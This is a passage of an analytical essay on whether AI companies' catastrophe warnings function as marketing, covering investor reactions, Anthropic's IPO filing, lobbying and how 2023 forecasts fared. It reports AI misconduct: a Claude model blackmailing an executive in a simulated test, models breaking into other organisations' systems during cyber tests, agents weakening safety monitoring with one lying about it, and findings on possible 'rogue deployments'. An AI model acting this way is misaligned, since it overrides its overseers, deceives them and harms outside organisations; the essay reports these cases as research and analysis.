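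The warnings that Hou and colleagues used also included storytelling. The Anthropic report describes a simulated company in which the AI model Claude threatens to reveal an executive's affair. The experiment is real, but it has a villain, a victim and a secret, and readers may have remembered it for the same reasons they remember HAL. Hou and colleagues did not test the warnings without this story.

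A bigger gap is how little these studies show about effects over time. Critics of science-fiction framing mostly worry about the effects of years of pictures and headlines, but Hou and colleagues measured opinions within a single session, and Kestin and Soares within a single evening. Among these studies, only Appel and colleagues and Brewer and colleagues went back to the same people later.

Brewer and colleagues have the best evidence on whether stories and wording change beliefs about AI, though it concerns news rather than fiction. Over the six months between their two surveys, people who followed technology news almost every day became more supportive of AI than those who rarely followed it, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. News coverage of AI was mostly hopeful at the time, with 55% of 114 sampled stories presenting AI as progress and 33% as a Pandora's box. If following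 the news did cause the change, months of alarming coverage could push opinion the other way. But the frequent followers may have become more supportive for other reasons.

Americans have since become used to chatbots and warnings about them. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that they viewed AI science more negatively than science in general or climate science. Their views did not improve between 2024 and 2025, and their strongest concern was about unintended consequences. That concern fits the media's growing attention to the dangers of AI, but the researchers leave open whether the coverage caused it. It could also have come from people's own experience with the technology.

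## Whether the warnings benefit AI companies

Most versions of the advertisement argument depend on the claim that AI companies benefit financially when people hear that their products could be catastrophic. This can be true whether or not anybody planned it. If it is true, investors should be keener on a company after a warning, or at least no less keen. If the warnings are deliberate marketing, companies should issue them when raising money and tone them down wherever a false statement could lead to a lawsuit. If the aim is to keep out smaller rivals, companies should support bills that would do so. Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public, in November 2026, makes some of these predictions easier to check.

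### How investors reacted

Two days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, Peck asked people in finance whether warnings about AI risk bothered them (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, 2026). Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, said no, because the end of civilisation did not come up in meetings with investors.

Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the fear might help AI companies. He argued that if AI is dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves, so optional spending becomes necessary. He added that a company wants this much attention before it sells shares.

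Singh's argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. A bank that fears AI-assisted hackers has a reason to buy AI that finds the weak points in its software first, but it can't buy protection from human extinction. Warnings about cyberattacks are therefore probably better for sales than warnings about extinction, though the same companies issue both and customers may not distinguish between them.

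Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Peck that investors were "all over the map". Some feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute everyone else's. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was more worried about ordinary failures, like the faulty update that wiped out much of the security company CrowdStrike's market value.

TechCrunch journalists were also divided, according to 凤凰网's Chinese summary of their discussion, *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). Kirsten Korosec argued that investors may take danger as a sign of a technical lead, so a frightening model could raise a company's valuation. Sean O'Kane thought incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face looked like signs that the companies did not fully understand their own models, not like polished publicity.

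These are a handful of opinions, and they conflict. Sarma's answer also gives little support to the argument that the warnings are advertising, since they can't attract investors who ignore them.

#### What share prices show

A better test would compare share prices just before and just after major warnings. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) applies this method to model releases. Shares that usually rise and fall with AI did better than other shares over periods of two to six trading days around 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The effect was weaker for 36 releases by other companies.

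Investors evidently pay more for shares when they see signs that AI is becoming more capable. A warning could have the same effect if it persuaded them that a model was powerful, but unlike a release, it gives customers nothing to buy. A similar study of warnings would also be harder because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when the 2023 letters came out or when Coxon resigned. Researchers would have to use the shares of the companies' suppliers and backers, such as Nvidia and Microsoft.

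Shen's count of *Wall Street Journal* articles, which gave some evidence on news coverage, came from a study of share prices. The study tested whether shares that are sensitive to news about a particular AI risk earn different returns. Shares sensitive to news in the category labelled "misinformation" earned more on average, as if investors wanted compensation for holding them. That news was largely about executive orders, state laws and companies' voluntary commitments, so the result may be evidence that investors care about AI policy. The study provides no evidence about warnings of catastrophe, because none of Shen's topics matched the category that would include them.

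A frightening story about AI may have moved the stock market. *AI speculation drives market swings after research blog post* reports that the Dow Jones index fell by about 800 points in the week that Citrini Research published a scenario in which AI causes mass unemployment and a severe downturn by 2028. Shares in DoorDash, American Express, Uber and Visa also fell. Other events that week could have caused the falls, so the timing is weak evidence that the scenario did. But AI might hurt those four companies, and the scenario gave investors a reason to sell their shares.

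An investor who expects AI to kill everyone can't make money by selling Anthropic shares and buying something else, because no investment would pay out after extinction. Share prices may therefore barely respond to warnings of extinction even if investors believe them, so steady prices are poor evidence that the danger is small.

#### Anthropic's share sale

Investors in Anthropic had an unusually direct chance to react to the warnings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in late May 2026. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.) In September, Coxon resigned and Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him.

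Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share, above the range it had expected, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares closed 17% higher on their first day of trading, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

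The warnings clearly did not put investors off. It is much harder to show that they helped, because Anthropic's rapid growth is enough to explain its high price. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. People betting on the company's value had hoped for more, and their estimates dropped by about 4% on the news.

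SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, raised $75 billion in June, almost as much as Anthropic, with a far shorter account of its risks. The comparison is loose because SpaceX also sells rockets and satellite internet, but a company evidently doesn't need to discuss danger at length to raise that much money.

### Warnings and fundraising

In *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026), the strongest evidence that the companies timed their warnings deliberately comes from a single fortnight. By 11 June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published papers calling for a global slowdown in frontier AI, including Anthropic's "When AI builds itself". In the same two weeks, both companies released their most powerful models yet, offered developers free tools and filed confidential paperwork to sell shares.

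In September, ten days after Dario Amodei published his essay arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). The company was about to sell shares at the time.

Frontier AI companies release models and raise money so often that almost any warning will fall close to one or the other, however suspicious the timing looks. Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was part of staying at the frontier. To show that warnings track fundraising, somebody would have to count them over several years and find that they were rarer when companies weren't raising money. A big jump in what AI can do could also produce that pattern, because it both frightens researchers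 and attracts investors.

The law also makes a planned campaign less likely, because it limits how American companies preparing to sell shares can promote the sale. When Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing on 1 June, it gave no price or number of shares and stated that the notice was not an offer to sell anything. Using research papers to excite investors during this period would have been legally risky.

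The events of June and September are better evidence that the companies don't act on their own advice. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. That position fits the argument that a careful company must build dangerous technology before a careless one does. It is a fair reason to criticise Anthropic, but it does not make the warning an advertisement.

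#### Warnings from before there was anything to sell

People were warning about AI long before these companies existed. According to a timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), the astronomer Martin Rees, Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT. AI was its main topic. Elon Musk later guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat and gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on making it safe.

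Musk had a stake in AI from December 2015, when he helped to found OpenAI. Rees, Price and most of the academics who signed the early letters had no such stake. Academics can gain attention, grants and book sales from a warning, but their incomes don't depend on a company's valuation.

The idea that AI could destroy humanity did not originate as marketing for AI companies' chatbots, but the companies could still have found it useful once they began selling them.

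### What Anthropic told investors under legal liability

The State of AI, a news site, argued after Coxon's resignation that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss". That was about to change, because a company selling shares in the United States must describe its risks in a prospectus, which its officers and directors sign, and investors can sue if it is false or misleading. Two days after the resignation, Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the lawyers would word such a "doozy of a risk factor".

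In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), made public on 26 October, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it, turned it into a weapon or gave it a high degree of autonomy. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company acknowledged that people "within our organization" shared this concern. Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at hiding their aims, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

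The subject of Anthropic's warnings is much more unusual than their length. The risk section fills 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, while SpaceX's filled 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta first sold shares. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that is not accused of threatening humanity, used 50,400. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common.

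#### Why the disclosure is ambiguous

Anthropic repeated the warning in its prospectus, where a lie could be expensive, but this doesn't prove that it means what it says, because the law punishes some omissions as well as lies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) explains that a risk is *material* if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. Companies can be liable for misleading half-truths about material risks. Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, and Hubinger had just published an estimate of his own. If Anthropic had left extinction out and something had gone badly wrong, investors could have used those statements as evidence in a lawsuit.

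A sensible lawyer would therefore have included the warning whether Anthropic's leaders believed it, doubted it or thought it was good publicity. Companies have little to lose by adding a warning, which is one reason why their risk disclosures are often generic. Including this one is therefore only weak evidence of what anyone believed.

The prospectus is more useful where Anthropic describes what has already happened than where it describes what AI "could" do, because a claim about past events can turn out to be false. According to Mills, the company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were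 pursuing goals beyond their tasks. A company takes a legal risk if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 an American appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company on those grounds, over a security flaw it already knew about.

#### Selling caution

Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is real, complains that Anthropic played it down in its prospectus. By his reading, the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling AI mostly as routine engineering, because the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. If Anthropic's leaders thought that talk of extinction attracted investors, it would have been odd to say so little about it there. But a company that had exaggerated the danger in public would also say less in a document its lawyers would review, so critics can cite the prospectus as evidence of exaggeration.

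Anthropic did advertise its caution to investors. Its founders wrote that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, and the company said it expected the market to reward reliable and secure AI. Ortutay suggests that the enormous risk, together with the enormous potential, is in some ways the main selling point. People who are afraid of AI have more reason to pay for a careful supplier, so Anthropic may gain more from general alarm than a company like Meta, which doesn't market itself as cautious. This incentive would explain why Anthropic warns more than its rivals, but so would its founders' own worries about AI.

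However, caution may also make a company less attractive to some investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to weigh its shareholders' profits against a wider purpose, in this case the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this might lead some investors to value the shares less. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

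Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about the risks to everyone else. This is partly because an IPO filing is written for investors. When Anthropic warns in the filing that AI might advance faster than anyone can make it safe, it gives harm to its own business as the consequence.

OpenAI's prospectus would allow a second comparison between what a company says in public and what it tells investors. That comparison may have to wait, because OpenAI's share sale is now expected in 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

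### What the warnings cost

Warnings can also lose companies money, which critics who call them advertisements rarely consider. Serazio, who thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch, also calls AI deeply unpopular and argues that people will pay for it only if it seems to belong in their lives. Warnings that AI might kill their children are unlikely to persuade them that it does.

Anthropic's list of risks includes several that its warnings could make worse. One is that a serious accident at any AI company could lead to a public backlash and sweeping new rules for the whole industry. Customers and legislators who have heard for years that catastrophe is possible would probably react more strongly to one. Some states have already given frontier AI companies new legal duties, though the warnings may not have caused this.

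The warnings could be expensive in court too. People who sue a company for negligence usually have to show that it could have foreseen the harm. Tobacco companies avoided admitting for decades that their products were dangerous. An AI company whose chief executive has published an estimate of the chance that AI will end the world will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a smaller disaster.

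The warnings may also lead staff to leave. Coxon took them seriously and concluded that he should not be helping. Anthropic lists the loss of key employees among its risks, and researchers who train frontier models are among the hardest to replace. The warnings probably also help it recruit people who want to work on safety, so their overall effect on staffing could be positive or negative.

Anthropic suffered the clearest loss, though over a refusal rather than a warning. It would not let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. According to Nolan, a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the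 label in September. The company warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

Anthropic's refusal to help with surveillance is evidence against the view that it talks about safety only to look good, because a company that cared only about sales would have had a strong reason to agree to such a large customer's demands. Any harm the refusal did to Anthropic's business was not a result of the open letters, since refusing to help with surveillance is different from predicting extinction.

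Nobody has added up these gains and losses, and doing so would be difficult. The losses are at least large enough that a company looking for easy publicity could find safer ways to get it.

### Rules to keep out rivals

Companies' positions on particular bills are a better guide to what they want than their general remarks about regulation. The suspicion that they want rules to protect themselves was strongest in May 2023, when Sam Altman proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Licensing is a classic way to keep competitors out, although Altman said that small companies and less capable models should be exempt. Even if OpenAI had wanted licences to exclude rivals, it had stopped asking for them by two years later, when Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's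 lead in AI.

In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, even though Altman and Demis Hassabis had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. The bill would have made developers write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. It would have affected the richest companies most and would not have applied to most start-ups. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the state senator who introduced the bill that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government.

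Anthropic took a middle position. It first asked legislators to weaken the bill, in particular by letting the state act only after a catastrophe. After they made some of the changes it wanted, Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder successor, SB 53, whose strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they had accepted similar federal or European ones.

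OpenAI and Google resisted rules aimed at companies of their own size, and Anthropic supported rules that would have bound it. This is close to the opposite of what the simple version of the theory predicts. Lazar and colleagues were right in 2023 to be suspicious of executives who proposed their own regulation, but on these bills the larger problem was that most of the companies opposed binding rules once legislators had written them.

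A stronger version of the argument is that regulation can hurt some AI companies more than others. Meta published its models for anyone to download and change, and under SB 1047 it could have been responsible for some of what other people did with them. Start-ups that built on free models worried that companies would stop releasing them. Anthropic keeps its models closed, so the bill threatened it less and might have removed some cheap competition. Anthropic's support for the bill could reflect public spirit, self-interest or both. Whether it would support a bill that burdened closed models more than open ones would be a better test of its motives.

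## Whether the claims about AI were inflated

Anyone who calls a warning criti-hype assumes that it exaggerates what AI can do, and enough has happened since 2023 to check that assumption. But "inflated" can mean that AI turned out less capable than the warnings claimed, that it did less harm, or that it is unlikely to wipe out humanity. These are separate questions, because AI could surpass people at mathematics without putting many of them out of work, and it could put many out of work without killing anyone.

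The 2023 pause letter made one plain claim about ability, that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". Its four questions are about what we *should* allow, so strictly speaking they can't turn out true or false, but people rarely ask whether to allow something they think impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply in AI Snake Oil is a good comparison because it covers the same subjects and states what they expected instead.

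| The letter's question | Narayanan and Kapoor in 2023 | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Should machines flood us with propaganda? | Writing propaganda is easy, and spreading it is the hard part | More propaganda, but little sign of a large effect |
| Should we automate away all the jobs? | The effect will be subtler, with power moving from workers to companies | US unemployment at 4.0%, with losses in a few occupations |
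| Should we develop minds that might outsmart us? | The letter makes models sound far more powerful than they are | AI solves famous open problems but is much weaker at messy work |
| Should we risk losing control? | This is speculative, and insecure products are the urgent problem | Agents have broken into other organisations' systems, with limited damage |

### What AI can do

Narayanan and Kapoor fairly criticized the letter's evidence, objecting that exams designed for people reveal little about usefulness at work. The only sources that the Future of Life Institute cited for human-competitive AI were OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and a paper by researchers at Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI.

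For two years, the evidence on usefulness favoured the critics. In a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, though they believed the tools had sped them up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that a later METR study found AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. When Anthropic surveyed its own staff in April 2026, their average estimate was a fourfold speed-up. They may be right, but the first trial is a reason not to rely on programmers' own estimates.

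#### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics provides much stronger evidence of AI's ability. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that under a smooth outside force, solutions can break down and speeds can become infinite. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, a combined total of roughly a century of machine time.

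*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster calling this "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", a reference to the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Buckmaster had no reason to flatter OpenAI, since he says it adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They objected strongly to how AI companies were behaving, but accepted that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". This admission is better evidence of the models' abilities than a company's own claims because it comes from experts who were criticising the companies.

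An open problem is also a better test than an exam, because nobody has written down the answer for a model to memorise. These proofs make Hanna and Bender's comparison of language models to Magic 8 Balls very hard to defend.

However, mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof, so a system can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. There is no such check for a marketing strategy. The proofs show that AI can reason at the highest level in at least one field, which is less than the general competence claimed in the letter.

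#### Speed

In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies warned that their employers might be close to automating AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside check on that claim. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team examined internal test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

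They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Still, all of these figures are above 1. A doubling is also well short of automation, because people still do part of the work.

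#### Messy work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a newer version of the complaint that exam scores overstate what AI can do. METR measures AI by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the longest tasks the AI can complete at a given success rate. Naam compared estimates on this scale with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the comparison is right, a model that can handle a 33-hour task on the benchmark can handle only about an hour of real work at OpenAI.

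The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated time horizons from a general index of AI ability, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But a large gap is plausible, since real tasks often have unclear goals and no answer key. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's researchers also report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

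#### Who exaggerated

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had expected much less progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat less. Mostly, only AI company leaders had expected too much. Todd suggests that when they predicted something within six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

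Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so this conclusion favors his own view, though he found that his own numbers had also been too low. The conclusion supports a mild version of the critics' charge. Executives did exaggerate how soon things would happen, but someone who ignored them and expected little would have been further off.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made a technical forecast that has held up well. They wrote in 2023 that making models bigger was no longer the main source of progress, and that new abilities and risks would come from connecting models to other software, which is a good description of the agents that followed. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates, with great uncertainty, that by early 2026 no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released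 a year earlier. A pause on training larger models would therefore not have stopped some of the progress that worried the letter's signatories. However, Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have underestimated how far progress would go.

### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, includes more predictions with specific dates than most warnings about AI. Emily Bender called it "Big Tech fan fiction", and Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". Both remarks appear in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a review of the scenario in MIT Technology Review.

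The scenario's authors graded their predictions for 2025 in February 2026. These are some of the results:

| Subject | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

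Overall, they found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally gives 75%. They also admitted that a graph they had published with the scenario contained an error. METR's time horizons had grown at two thirds of the pace shown on that graph, but slightly faster than the pace shown on the corrected one.

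The authors were assessing their own predictions, but other people have reached similar conclusions. In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker* rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, 13 as "emerging", four as behind and nine as not yet testable. Johannes Haus, a consultant who tracks 66 claims from the scenario, put actual progress at about 70% of the predicted pace until late 2026.

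By August the authors' own estimate had risen to 70–90%. Three months later they used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI was speeding up AI research by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the speedup five months ahead of the scenario. All the uncertainty in METR's assessment also applies to this calculation.

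According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review found that the scenario had been largely right about revenue, power use, data-centre spending, and AI's coding and hacking abilities, but badly wrong about society, the economy and regulation. This makes sense because the successful forecasts mostly continued existing trends, while the effects on society depended on how millions of people would react.

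The authors' forecasts for the next few years have also changed a lot. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers was late 2029. It moved to mid-2028 in the spring, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 by August. Eli Lifland, another author, gave a range in August from June 2027 to October 2070, with a 10% chance of a later date. By November, all the authors who made forecasts expected AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down. A date that moves by two years within months deserves little confidence, although it is sensible to revise a forecast when new evidence arrives.

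"Fan fiction" was therefore an unfair description of the scenario's numbers. It better describes the two endings, which nobody can check yet. OpenAI's revenue does not confirm the ending in which AI kills everyone.

### Propaganda and jobs

#### Propaganda

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about propaganda has been more accurate than their forecast about AI's abilities, although AI can write persuasive propaganda. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein and colleagues had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, write articles based on real covert propaganda. About 24% of Americans agreed with the propagandists' claims without reading an article, compared with 44% after reading GPT-3's articles and 47% after reading the originals.

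Propagandists have also used AI. In *Generative Propaganda*, Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a website with ties to Russia before and after it adopted OpenAI's models. The site then published more disinformation on a wider range of subjects, and the new articles were about as persuasive as the old ones. This is a small-scale version of the flood the letter's drafters feared, although more articles don't necessarily mean more readers.

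In late 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world. About half were not meant to deceive anyone, and they thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. They were testing a view they already held, and a campaign that worked well might never be discovered. But Second Thoughts reports that an *AI 2027* co-author, who had no obvious reason to play down the danger, has also acknowledged that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

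Chatbots may weaken the argument that distribution is the hard part, because a popular chatbot already has an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had chatbots discuss politics with almost 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This was an experiment, so it shows what a company or government could do with a chatbot, but not that any has done it.

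#### Jobs

AI has not come close to automating away all the jobs. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, HRD America reports, up from 3.5% when the letter came out. According to Fortune, Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month.

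The count could be too high or too low, because a company with falling sales may prefer to blame AI and one that has replaced staff with software may prefer not to mention it. The count also leaves out people whom companies never hired. Goldman sees AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. But building data centres has created work, and related construction employment is 319,000 above its earlier trend.

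These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of a subtler effect, but they don't test the two researchers' main prediction, that AI would shift power from workers to a few companies. Data on wages and on who receives the profits would test that better. It is also early, since employers have had AI agents that can do long tasks for only a short time and are often slow to reorganise work around a new technology.

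The letter's question about jobs mentioned "the fulfilling ones", and the Fields medallists' complaint resembles that part. They argued that solving a problem is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding, and that a rush of AI proofs could destroy the slow work through which people develop ideas and train students. They did not say that mathematicians were losing their jobs. Mathematicians could keep their salaries and still lose much of what made the work worth doing, and that loss would not appear in unemployment figures.

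Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He points out that ideas of what counts as understanding, or as a valid proof, have changed before, and that a community of mathematicians can interpret an AI's proof as it would a human one. Nguyen works for a company that the criticism covers, but he is right that these ideas have changed.

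The headline of Howlett's (2026) Scientific American article, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, suggests the familiar image of an attack by machines, but the medallists never used the word "invasion". They blamed the decisions of the people in charge of AI.

### Loss of control

The attack on Hugging Face was one of several incidents. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear about it until September, Information Age reported. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

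ABC News described two further cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

These cases show that agents sometimes do serious things nobody asked for, but not how often, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and agents carry out an enormous number of tasks.

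METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a more systematic study of the danger, covering the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. The two findings are compatible, because an agent that can start running unnoticed may still be far from able to survive a determined effort to shut it down.

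Narayanan and Kapoor were right in 2023 that AI would become a security problem. But they expected people to hack AI assistants, and wrote that the danger did not depend on a large advance in AI's abilities. In the Hugging Face case, the models did the hacking, and they needed considerable skill to get out. The letter's signatories were closer on that point, although nothing close to a loss of control of civilisation has happened.

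### What remains of the sceptical case

#### Seymour on goals

The incidents are consistent with Richard Seymour's argument that language models have no goals of their own. An agent might disable a monitor without wanting anything, because its training rewarded finishing tasks and the monitor was in the way. But Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whether or not the models wanted the test answers.

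Seymour's argument works better against claims about extinction than against claims about loss of control in this limited sense. To take over the world, an AI would probably have to pursue the same goal for months, in situations very unlike its training and against people trying to stop it. Most of the published incidents show an agent doing something unwanted during a single task. The incidents might stay small and scattered, as Seymour's view suggests, if a model's apparent goals change with every new instruction, but takeover becomes more plausible if those goals persist across many tasks. Researchers can test whether they persist, and METR's use of the word "motive" suggests that it expects at least some consistency.

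#### Newport on superintelligence

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI, that it may be impossible, and that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough. Companies reply that AI will work out the missing steps by improving itself, which Newport calls a story that futurists have told since the 1960s.

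Developers train a model and then find out what it can do, so the lack of a design for superintelligence is weaker evidence that it won't be built than the lack of a design would be for a bridge. Nobody had a design for a machine that could solve Navier–Stokes either. An idea from the 1960s can also become practical later. METR's finding that AI probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is a rough measurement of the process that Newport dismisses.

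This doesn't prove that the process will continue until it produces superintelligence. Each further improvement may be harder to find, and experiments still take time and computing power. Newport could be right that language models will stall. His case would be stronger if he named something they will not be able to do by a certain date, so that others could check.

Newport is more convincing about the Hugging Face attack. He says that OpenAI took a common technology, removed its restrictions, added dangerous features and ran it with weak containment to do well on a hacking test. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the motorway and hoping that one wins a navigation contest before it crashes. He therefore expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

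Blaming the company is compatible with the warning about control. If a carmaker recklessly releases a car whose brakes don't work, the carmaker is at fault and the car is also out of control. Newport doesn't believe in superintelligence, but he concludes, much as the pause letter's signatories do, that someone should intervene because the companies won't reform themselves.

### From ability to extinction

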